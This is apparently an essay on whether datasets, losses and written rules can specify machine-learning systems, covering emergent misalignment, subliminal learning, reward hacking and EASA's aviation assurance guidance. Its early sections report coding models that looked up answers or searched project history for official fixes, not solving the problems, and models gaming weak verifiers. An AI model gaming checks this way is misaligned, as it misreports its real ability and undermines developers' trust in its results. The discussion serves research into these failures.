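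Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. Before fine-tuning a model, they compared its internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training prompts. Questions closer to the training prompts by this measure tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise report that the original model's internal activity can predict the fine-tuned model's scores.

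These results make emergent misalignment less mysterious, but the dataset alone still isn't enough to predict how the trained model will behave. The prediction also requires the original model, and someone has to think of the test questions. Even a perfect prediction would only describe what the model will do.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the data gives a human reader even less indication of what the model will learn. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. After removing outputs that weren't properly formatted lists of numbers, they fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the sequences and asked it about its favourite animal. In one set-up, the share of answers mentioning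 wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Developers set the size of this addition by choosing its rank. The 50.4% result came at rank 32, while the figure was 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the rank-32 figure fell to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared. However, Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to those models.

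If subliminal learning is a side effect of certain settings, developers have less reason to fear it but more reason to doubt that data can specify a system. Training on the same 10,000 lists of numbers produced a preference for wolves at one rank and almost none at another. Picard and colleagues wanted a dataset to specify only the intended function, but no reviewer could check that by reading the numbers.

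### Written rules for language models

Companies that train language models also write documents about how the models should behave. The best-known is the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as a "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, that it meant the document to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. Under such a document, a refusal for any other reason is an unintended function, even if the reward encouraged it.

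OpenAI also tests models against the Model Spec, which is a written version of part of the ideal specification. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, these tests use routine and difficult scenarios, with prompts that AI systems generate and experts review. Reward is one of the tools for producing a model that follows the Model Spec, but a separate test would have little point if high reward were enough to make a model correct.

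The document also has weaknesses as a specification. OpenAI describes the default conversational style in the earlier version as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Two testers could easily disagree about whether an answer is warm enough, just as they could about a requirement to warn the crew "when appropriate". Examples may help, as labelled pictures help to explain "pedestrian". But a developer who found an example that contradicted the document would at least know that one of them had to change.

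### Better rewards and broader data

Defenders can reply that both failures come from poor design, and better rewards and more varied data would fix them. Considerable evidence supports this. The stricter verifier prevented the shortcut in the train puzzles. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their network then handled coins placed anywhere.

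Better rewards also work on less artificial tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and scientific questions, with another language model as the verifier. A weak verifier agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of judgements, and a strong one on 92%. The training reward rose sharply with the weak verifier while the panel's scores improved much less, but the two stayed close with the strong verifier. The panel still rejected 15–21% of the points the strong verifier newly credited in medicine and 19–28% in science.

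An exact check can work even better. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models had to explain which features had determined a decision. Training against an exact check raised the average score on unseen cases from 0.73 to 0.87. Under a degraded check, one model learned to cite eight features when only three mattered. But an exact check requires an independent way to establish the right answer, which the developers of a pedestrian detector lack. Without one, reward can rise while answers become less correct, as happened with a language model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), though a correction reversed the trend.

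Researchers disagree about how much imperfect rewards matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In one, training is robust to a verifier's mistakes, and any cheating comes from the original model. In the other, training makes the cheating worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates in released models ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A low rate may not hold on other tasks, since *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

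*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) reported that nearly every leading coding model it tested, none of them from OpenAI, had tried to look up the answers to hard programming problems instead of solving them. Some searched the project's history for the official fix. According to the paper, the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers, and kept doing it where nothing leaked. If so, fixing the reward for future models won't remove the habit from models already trained.

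Broadening the training data has a similar limit. Moving a few coins worked because the researchers already knew that the coin had always been at the right-hand end, and could add levels where it wasn't. Developers must anticipate every such distinction before deployment, which Shah and colleagues consider a core difficulty. Extra data that doesn't draw these distinctions may only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but when they asked it to format its answers like the code in the training data, the rate was 22.3%.

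## Can statistical guarantees supply what the examples leave open?

Developers can't foresee every distinction that training data should capture. A defender of data can accept this and propose a weaker specification. It would state which conditions the system will meet, how often each will occur and what share of errors is acceptable, but not the right output for every input. The conditions and their frequencies form a probability distribution. Datasets are then samples from it, which engineers use as evidence that a network errs rarely enough.

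For the runway network, the requirement might be that no more than one distance estimate in 100,000 is off by more than half a metre, over all the landings a fleet will make. This covers pictures that nobody has taken yet, and it doesn't depend on a particular network, so engineers can write it before training and keep it when they replace the network. The permitted rate also passes Turner's test, because developers who find too many errors will change the network rather than the rate.

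*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that governments use statistical guarantees to regulate AI. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs, and a statistical test would then check the system without looking inside it. This keeps the value judgement separate from the measurement. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. But the proposed test only estimates how often small random changes to inputs would make the network's answer wrong. For whole categories of input, it starts only from examples the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out those the network gets wrong before any change is made.

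Permitting an error rate would also change aviation practice. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that engineers allocate failure probabilities to hardware but not to software, where the guidance is deliberately based on a rigorous process instead. A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same picture, so chance affects its failures only through which pictures it receives.

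### Bounds from the training data

The in-sample error is a network's average error on the data used to build it. The out-of-sample error is its expected error on new inputs in operation, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. A network that gets 1% of its training pictures wrong and 4% of new ones has a gap of 3 percentage points. Developers can measure the in-sample error but not the out-of-sample error, so they want a guarantee that the gap is small.

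The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, writes such a guarantee as follows in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning:

$$P_{D_{\text{train}}\sim\chi}\big(G(f,D_{\text{train}})<\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta$$

Here f is the trained model, D_train is a training set drawn from the input space χ, G is the generalisation gap, and ε is the largest gap the developers will tolerate. The guarantee can fail if they happen to draw a misleading training set, and δ limits the probability of that.

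For a network chosen in advance, the error on a large random sample is a good guide to the error on new inputs. Training, however, chooses a network because it does well on the sample. A classical bound therefore has to hold for every network that training might have chosen, and it gets weaker as that family of networks gets more flexible. For yes-or-no outputs, the usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who published the underlying theory in 1971. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen.

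EASA's concept paper gives this bound:

$$G(\hat f,D_{\text{train}})<\sqrt{\frac{d_{vc}\,\log\!\left(\dfrac{2|D_{\text{train}}|}{d_{vc}}\right)+\log\!\left(\dfrac{1}{\delta}\right)}{|D_{\text{train}}|}}$$

The hat on f marks it as the model that training returned, d_vc is the VC dimension of the model family, and |D_train| is the number of training examples. Suppose the VC dimension is one million, the developers have ten million examples, and they accept a failure probability of 0.001. With natural logarithms, the bound is

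$$\sqrt{\frac{10^6\times\ln 20+\ln 1000}{10^7}}\approx\sqrt{0.30}\approx 0.55$$

If this network gets 1% of its training examples wrong, the bound guarantees only that it will get at most 56% of new inputs wrong, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Accepting a higher failure probability hardly helps, because the term it would reduce, ln 1000, adds only about 7 to a total of 3 million. More data lowers the bound slowly, and bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples.

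A large network's VC dimension may also be far above a million. Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit random labels perfectly, which suggests a VC dimension at least as large as the number of training examples. If the VC dimension equals the number of examples, the formula gives 0.83 or more for a dataset of any size.

EASA concedes that bounds for neural networks and other large models are usually too loose to be useful unless developers collect an unreasonable amount of training data. It bases this on a 2020 report from CoDANN, its joint project with the Zurich start-up Daedalean, but doesn't rule out that developers could soon use sharper bounds. A network with a loose bound may still be good, because the bound has to allow for the worst network in the family, and training may return a much better one.

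Theorists have been trying to derive bounds that use more information about the particular network that training produces. They call a bound vacuous if it allows so many errors that it is of no use to developers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, explains why bounds that count parameters are often vacuous for modern networks. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says the same of many bounds based on the size of the weights, and derives alternatives that depend on the individual network. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) obtains non-vacuous bounds for networks with very many parameters by training them with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the result. It demonstrates these bounds on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

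*Bound to Disagree* (2026) relies on a surrogate, a second model whose error is easier to bound. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 4% of inputs and disagrees with the original network on at most 2%, the original can be wrong on at most 6%.

"Non-vacuous" is a low standard for an aircraft, since an error bound of 40% on classifying the ten digits would meet it. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) still judge the bounds for large networks too loose to satisfy EASA's demand for a bound set in advance. They avoid the problem for a collision-avoidance network by checking its output at every point on a finite grid of inputs against a table of correct advice, but no such table exists for photographs of runways.

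### Bounds from an independent test set

Developers can get a much tighter bound if they finish the network before they look at the test pictures. The bound then has to hold for only one network, so the number of parameters no longer affects it. EASA suggests this approach for the time being, and notes that it requires a large test set in addition to the training set.

Suppose the network's true error rate is p. The probability that it gets n independent pictures right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

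$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a network has no failures in 300,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is just under 1 in 100,000. A network with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but pictures from the same video are not. Suppose the 300,000 pictures come from 1,000 landings, each filmed for 30 seconds at ten pictures a second. If the sun shines into the camera during one landing, the network may get all 300 pictures from that landing wrong. In the extreme case, where the network gets either all or none of each landing's pictures right, the developers have only 1,000 independent trials, and the test supports an error rate of about 3 in 1,000.

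The labels must also be correct. In the cleanest dataset that Northcutt and colleagues audited, 0.15% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, 300,000 labels would include 450 wrong ones. A perfect network would appear to fail 450 times, and a network that had learned the labellers' mistakes would get a perfect score. Developers who want to support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore need far better labels than any in that audit, or at least an independent check of every apparent failure. That check would still miss cases where the network and the label were wrong in the same way.

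Testing several networks on the same test set can also invalidate the guarantees unless developers control the process carefully, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report of a second project by EASA and Daedalean. If 20 inadequate networks each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers could allow for this by testing each network on about 600,000 pictures instead of 300,000.

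### From errors per picture to failures per flight

Safety engineers set failure limits per flight or flight hour, whereas a test set gives an error rate per picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 1 in 100,000 means an error roughly every three hours. If every error were dangerous, that rate would be far too high for a function that may fail only once in a billion hours. Testing that limit directly would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft.

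Most systems combine many pictures before they act, which makes the requirement on each picture much easier to meet. Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The system is a backup for a pilot who is already looking for signs, so the safety analysis rates its failure as minor. Pai derives a requirement at each level from that analysis.

| Level | Requirement |
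|---|---|
| Warning function | It malfunctions at most once in 1,000 flight hours. |
| Learned component | It fails to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. |
| Rule for combining pictures | It confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least 6 of 12 pictures. |
| Network | It misses the sign in at most 10% of pictures. |

The component fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 pictures. If the misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of failure is

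$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

At p = 0.1 this is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the permitted rate. The network could miss 12.4% of pictures before the component exceeded its limit. Pai then uses a standard inequality to calculate how many test pictures are needed to estimate the network's error rate closely enough. The margin is 1.2 percentage points, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%. Estimating the rate to within that margin, with a 0.001 chance of being off by more, takes at least 26,393 independent samples.

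This is a good model for a statistical requirement, because engineers can trace the 10% figure to a judgement about safety. But the 12 pictures show the same sign in quick succession. If glare makes the network miss all 12 or none, a network that misses 10% of pictures will fail on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges that the pictures aren't independent. The paper uses independence only to set the requirements and says engineers must not assume it when they verify the system. It also argues that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and the worst case, so the derived requirements are adequate. The glare example counts against this argument, because the network meets the 10% requirement while the component fails the requirement from which the 10% was derived.

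Engineers can avoid the difficulty by testing directly whether the component meets its requirement. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, with no failures. That is feasible for a backup whose failure is minor, but Pai's example doesn't show that it would be feasible for a system the aircraft depends on.

### Whether the sample represents operation

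A test result is evidence of performance in operation only if the test pictures come from the distribution the aircraft will encounter. Cima and colleagues call this an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data, and examine monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs during flight. A monitor can reject a picture unlike any in the development data, but it may not detect that a familiar condition has become more common.

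Suppose the runway network makes errors on 0.1% of pictures in clear air and 2% in fog. If fog affects 1% of landings, the overall error rate is about 0.12%, and the network meets a limit of 0.2%. At an airport where fog affects 20% of landings, the same network has an error rate of 0.48% and exceeds the limit. Airlines can obey an operational design domain that forbids landing in fog, but they can't make fog occur on exactly 1% of days. By Turner's test, the frequencies are therefore a description, which engineers must correct when it doesn't match the weather, while the permitted error rate is a specification.

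EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP, partly to find out how developers could show that a dataset is complete and representative. *MLEAP Final report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) identifies more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviews more than 80 references. Galibert and colleagues tried the most promising methods on tables of numbers, images and speech. None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the factors, their results always needed expert analysis, and they gave no helpful results for speech. Galibert and colleagues still found the methods useful for structuring an assessment. They recommended starting from the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps.

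The project also tested generalisation bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. Galibert and colleagues note that all such bounds depend on assumptions about data quality, and recommend supplementing the bounds with simulation, error analysis and other statistical tests. Developers of deep networks therefore can't use a bound to make up for uncertainty about whether the data is representative, because the bound depends on the same data.

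### Which errors the rate permits

To calculate an error rate, somebody has to know which answers are right. Pai proves that if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the expected out-of-sample error equals the probability of failure. In the proof, each input comes with its correct response, so the distribution covers both. For the runway network, a surveyor can supply the right answer by measuring the distance. For a pedestrian detector, the right answer for a person in a wheelchair depends on the labelling rule, so two car makers with different rules could film the same streets and set the same error rate, yet need different networks.

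The rate also provides no way to judge a single failure, just as the 90% target for recognising pedestrians didn't. Hardware engineers face a similar limitation when they buy a relay that may fail once in 100,000 operations. But they also have a drawing that shows when the relay should close, so they can identify each failure and look for its cause.

A detector can also meet an average error limit when its errors are concentrated in one place. The "No Entry" detector could miss every sign at one small airport and still meet its limit, if fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations were there and it made almost no mistakes elsewhere. Pilots taxiing at that airport would never get a warning. Galibert and colleagues raise this problem by asking what 95% accuracy means and how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed.

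Engineers can respond by setting separate limits for different airports, kinds of weather or kinds of mistake, much as Kuwajima and colleagues did in their table of driving conditions. This improves the requirement considerably, but each limit needs its own evidence. With a limit of 1 error in 100,000 for each of fifty conditions, developers would need 300,000 independent test pictures per condition, or 15 million in total, even if the network made no mistakes. A child stepping out from behind a parked van might appear in only one picture in 100,000, so finding 300,000 such pictures by random sampling would mean searching through 30 billion. Developers would have to stage or simulate most of them, and then show that the network's errors on those pictures predicted its errors on real streets well.

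## What does aviation guidance treat as the specification?

European aviation guidance makes written requirements the standard for a learned component and adds others for its data and training. The most detailed account is Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024. It sets numbered objectives for applicants, the companies seeking approval for a product. EASA calls these objectives, which aren't law, a first usable set meant to give applicants an early view of what it may expect.

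EASA keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole but accepts that the design layers that depend on learning need different methods, which it calls learning assurance. Developers must find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component "satisfies the applicable requirements at a specified level of performance" and handles new and difficult inputs. By this definition, a low loss matters only if it helps the component meet its requirements.

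### From a V to a W

EASA's version of the V-shaped development process is a W. According to EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), the W came out of their first joint project, in 2020. The W consists of a learning V and an implementation V because developers produce the network twice. They first train a model, often on powerful computers on the ground, and then turn it into software or circuits for the aircraft's computer. EASA calls the first version the trained model and the second the inference model.

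In the learning V, developers write requirements, prepare data, train the model and test it. In the implementation V, they convert the model, develop the code that runs it and test that code on the aircraft's hardware. EASA considers conventional methods sufficient at the two outer ends of the W, where engineers validate the component's requirements and later verify that the integrated component meets them. Most of the new objectives concern the steps in between, which developers may repeat many times.

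### Requirements before training

Under Objective DA-02, the applicant writes requirements for the learned component, which includes the model and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. They must cover safety, information security, function, operation and interfaces. For the runway network, they might include the following:

- The component shall estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line ten times a second.
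- At least 99% of its estimates shall be within half a metre of the true distance.
- It shall warn the autopilot when a picture is outside the conditions it was designed for.

Engineers can write all three before taking any pictures, and can keep them if they discard the network. They are high-level requirements, like HLR-12 for the gear warning. None of them specifies how to compute a distance from pixels, in the way that LLR-31 specifies what to do with heights and speeds.

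The applicant also defines the component's operational design domain, or ODD, under Objective DA-03. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain, which states the conditions for the whole system. The operational domain might include rain and darkness, while the ODD adds details that matter to a camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on another; for example, the minimum brightness might be lower when the runway lights are on. Under Objective DA-07, the applicant validates the ODD along with the other requirements, and EASA expects subject experts to review the ODD's parameters, ranges and interdependencies.

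The ODD covers inputs that no one has collected yet, which a set of examples can't do. But EASA also lets developers narrow the ODD to conditions in which the model performs well enough. Suppose the runway network meets its accuracy requirement except in heavy rain. The developers could train it on more pictures of rain or exclude heavy rain from the ODD. If they exclude it, they are changing the ODD to fit the network, so by Turner's test the new limit starts as a description of what the network can do and becomes a specification when they hold later versions of the network to it.

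Heyn and colleagues' interviewees described a similar problem, in which the available data determined the ODD. EASA's process partly guards against this by requiring the applicant to trace the ODD to the operational domain. If the ODD excludes heavy rain but the aircraft may still land in it, engineers can see the gap and must decide how to steer without the network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds EASA's guidance on defining and tracing an ODD limited.

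### Requirements for the data

Objective DA-04 covers data quality requirements (DQRs), which EASA based partly on ED-76A, a standard for aeronautical data. They cover accuracy, resolution, origin, protection against corruption, relevance to the intended use, completeness and representativeness, as well as how people label the data and how independent the training, validation and test sets must be.

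The applicant then collects data to fit the ODD and the DQRs (DM-01), checks the labels (DM-02-SL) and verifies the data throughout its preparation (DM-07). To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the examples in each. With five ranges of sun height, four levels of rain and three runway surfaces, the runway team would have 60 boxes. An empty box would show a missing combination, such as low sun on a wet concrete runway. EASA warns that this method may be too shallow for pictures because nobody can list every possible background.

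Under the regulator's rules, a dataset must meet requirements. The conclusion that the dataset is therefore not the final standard is an interpretation, but the objectives support it well. If an image's label violates the annotation requirements, the applicant must correct the label.

Banks and Ashmore could accept all of this and still call training data an abstract form of low-level requirements, since engineers also check ordinary low-level requirements against higher-level ones. EASA's process is compatible with placing the data at that level, but it does not support using a dataset without written requirements above it.

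### The loss and the architecture

Objective LM-01 calls for the applicant to describe the model's architecture. Objective LM-02 calls for requirements on the learning process, including the learning algorithm, the loss function, the starting weights, the settings and the expected performance on each dataset. The applicant must also describe the loss function's "link to the performance metrics".

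This link matters if, for example, developers train the runway network with squared error but the requirement is that 99% of its estimates be within half a metre.

| Network | Errors | Average loss | Estimates within half a metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 metres on every picture | 0.16 | 100% |
| B | None on 98% of pictures, 1 metre on the other 2% | 0.02 | 98% |

Network A meets the requirement and network B fails it, although B's loss is one eighth of A's. If the loss were the specification, B would be the better network. Under EASA's process, the developers would have to explain why they minimised squared error when the requirement limits how many errors exceed half a metre.

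EASA lists the loss among "requirements", but these are requirements on how to train the model. Calling the loss a recorded engineering choice is an interpretation of LM-02. A team that said it would train with squared error but used another loss would break a process requirement, however the resulting network behaved.

Some of these choices also count as derived requirements, because no higher-level requirement calls for them. EASA says derived requirements can come from the operational design domain, data quality requirements, data processing, the architecture, the learning requirements, generalisation bounds and implementation. Under Objective DA-08, the applicant passes derived requirements to the people responsible for the whole system and its safety assessment. Under DA-09, the applicant validates them and determines their effect on safety.

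For example, the runway team might shrink every picture to 256 by 256 pixels so that the network can process ten a second. No aircraft-level requirement calls for that size, and shrinking a picture that much may erase a faded centre line. The safety assessors need to know this even if the network does well on the test set, because the test set may contain few faded lines.

This is the closest EASA's guidance comes to treating the loss, data and architecture as a specification of the system, since all three give rise to requirements. But under the guidance, if the trained model falls short on the test set, developers may correct or add to the data, or change the training settings, and then try again. They change the training recipe to satisfy the component's requirements, so by Turner's test those requirements govern the recipe, although the recipe still governs how the team carries out training.

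EASA's rules for ready-made models support the same reading, because they let an applicant use a model without having chosen its loss or training data but still require the applicant to say what the component must do. An applicant who buys a trained model doesn't have to satisfy LM-02, and the data objectives apply only to a new test set. The applicant may rely on the supplier's documents for several other learning objectives, but must meet those objectives another way if the documents are inadequate. The requirements for the component (DA-02) still apply in full. EASA also wants the applicant to analyse functions of the model that the aircraft doesn't need and prepare to deactivate them.

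### Requirements on repeatability

EASA recognises that a training recipe may not determine a single network. Under Objective LM-07-SL, the applicant balances two sources of error, bias and variance, and provides evidence that training is reproducible. Bias is high when the model family is too simple to fit the wanted function, and variance is high when the family is so flexible that the trained model can change a lot when the training examples change.

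Objective LM-11 calls for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. EASA suggests examining what happens when developers replace some examples, add noise or introduce labelling errors. It also mentions random starting weights and changes to the settings. The runway team might train ten networks with different seeds and compare their estimates at dusk, in rain and with worn markings.

These objectives address D'Amour and colleagues' finding that networks with similar test scores can behave differently on other inputs, but a team could meet them without detecting such differences. For LM-08, EASA proposes measuring bias by the mean in-sample error and variance by how much that error varies. If the runway team compared only average errors, it could miss large differences in rare conditions.

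Tests required by other objectives could reveal those differences. The applicant verifies the trained model's stability across the whole operational design domain (LM-12) and its robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13), including rare cases and inputs designed to cause errors. These tests apply to the chosen network, so the applicant doesn't have to show that every possible seed would produce a good one. But the applicant still has to think of a condition, such as faded markings, before testing it. The applicant also proposes the acceptable levels of stability, robustness, bias and variance, since EASA sets no universal values.

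### Testing against requirements

In Objective LM-10, EASA asks for "requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour". This is separate from the test set evaluation in Objective LM-09, so EASA doesn't treat a good test score as enough. Testers also write test cases for each requirement they can check at this stage and confirm that the cases cover all the requirements.

For instance, the runway team might require estimates to stay within half a metre when tyre marks partly cover the centre line. A tester could collect pictures of such runways at several known distances. The test set might contain only two such pictures, so errors on both would hardly change the overall score.

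EASA recommends requirements-based testing methods for the trained model, but calls them necessary for the inference model, the version that will fly, once engineers integrate it into the component (IMP-11). The reason may simply be that some requirements, such as response time, make sense only on the aircraft's computer.

Near the end of the process, the applicant checks that verification is complete. For Objective LM-16, EASA proposes evaluating performance over all pairs of ODD parameters, which takes much less testing than covering every complete combination. Ten parameters divided into four ranges each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, complete combinations. The same parameters form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of ranges, so testers need to cover only 720 combinations of two ranges, and a single picture can cover 45 of them, one for each pair.

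Checking pairs of values can still miss an unintended function. In the learned version of the gear warning, the recordings contained no slow flight with the flaps up. If the four inputs were treated as ODD parameters, checking pairs would reveal that gap, and the developers might add a slow, high flight with the flaps up and the gear locked. Every pair of values would then appear in the data. But the warning should be silent on that flight under both HLR-12 and the unwanted rule that mutes it when the flaps are up. The developers still wouldn't have tried the one case that separates the two rules, a slow, low flight with the flaps up and the gear unlocked.

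EASA says that these completeness checks support confidence that there is no unintended behaviour, and it relies on explainability for further support. It doesn't claim that coverage of pairs proves this.

### The model as a standard for its code

Under Objective LM-15, the applicant should write a description of the trained model once it has passed its tests. This description links the two Vs. Under Objective IMP-02, the applicant validates it along with the requirements for implementation. EASA proposes no method for either objective.

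Engineers then convert the model into a form that the aircraft's computer can run. They may remove parts needed only for training, change the file format or use simpler arithmetic. Under Objective IMP-06, they verify that the conversion has not "adversely altered the defined model properties". EASA expects this to require special methods, such as mathematical proof, and expects engineers to set tolerances for differences between the outputs of the original and converted models. Ordinary guidance for airborne software applies to the code.

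Suppose the trained runway model returns 0.50 metres for a picture and the inference model returns 0.52. The engineers accept the difference because it is within their tolerance of 0.05 metres. For another picture, the trained model returns 0.50 and the inference model returns 0.80. This difference exceeds the tolerance, so the engineers have to investigate the code or the conversion, even if a surveyor later finds that 0.80 was closer to the true value.

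EASA says that verification of the inference model aims to show that it "behaves adequately compared to the trained model". This can be interpreted as making the trained model the standard that the inference model has to match, although EASA doesn't call the trained model a specification. Requiring validation of the model description also gives it a role much like that of a low-level requirement, because programmers can write code from it. If the description gives a weight of 0.37 and the code uses 0.73, a reviewer can identify the mistake without knowing what the weight is for.

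Mattioli and colleagues suggest that a model's parameters could count as detailed requirements, and this arrangement also answers Kroes's objection to that suggestion. In EASA's process, the parameters are a standard for a separate product, the code, while the trained model must still meet the requirements written under DA-02. The applicant also tests the inference model directly against those requirements, so an inference model that accurately reproduces a bad trained model can still fail.

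### The industry's draft standard

EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are writing a standard for the same purpose, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about a processor for neural networks, describes the standard as another W-shaped process that builds extensively on existing guidance, including DO-178C. It also says that regulators are expected to recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance. Applicants could then show compliance with the coming European rules by following it.

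The standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE reported that the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and that they aimed to publish in June 2026. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December.

The draft calls the document that links the two Vs the Machine Learning Model Description (MLMD). *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies the process to a model that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight, and the MLMD passes from the learning V to the implementation V. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) concerns the same step, in which the airborne code must preserve the meaning of the trained model.

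The committee's slides describe the problem with the layer above more directly than EASA does. Machine-made low-level design, unlike source code, is described there as "not directly traceable to functional needs". This remark is from a slide about the committee's 2021 *Statement of Concerns*, so it explains why the committee thought a new standard was necessary and isn't a rule in the draft.

SAE International and EUROCAE propose managing the problem through system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process. In their slides, they describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting errors. These two statements are consistent only if "correct" means the model meets its thresholds. A correct runway network could then give a wrong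 estimate for a particular picture, if such errors were rare enough.

### European rules since 2025

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA planned to base them on Issue 2 of the concept paper. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

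EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly written knowledge) and systems that act with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). Because reinforcement learning is included, EASA also has to consider how rewards relate to requirements.

Many of the learning objectives have changed less than their labels suggest. Christensen and colleagues compared the objectives relevant to their collision-avoidance work:

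| Subject | Issue 2 | Proposed Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the trained model on the test set | LM-09 | SU-LM-10 |
| Requirements-based verification of the trained model | LM-10 | SU-LM-11, almost word for word |
| Generalisation bounds | LM-04 | Split into S-LM-06, before testing, and SU-LM-14, after it |
| Requirements-based verification of the inference model | IMP-11 | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |
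| Stability and robustness of the inference model | IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Merged into SU-IMP-07 |
| Completeness of verification | LM-16 and IMP-12 | SUR-DA-14 and SURK-DA-15 |

Keeping LM-10 matters most for the specification question, because it means developers still test the trained model separately against written requirements. LM-04 separates a guarantee that developers calculate in advance from one that they check with test data.

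*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3, says that EASA calls the operational domain and the ODD a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a rule that someone wrote, but they can establish that it occurred within the declared conditions, which is a much weaker kind of trace. If the runway network gives a wrong distance in light rain, an investigator can learn from the ODD that the network should have worked in light rain, but not what the right distance was for that picture or why the network got it wrong.

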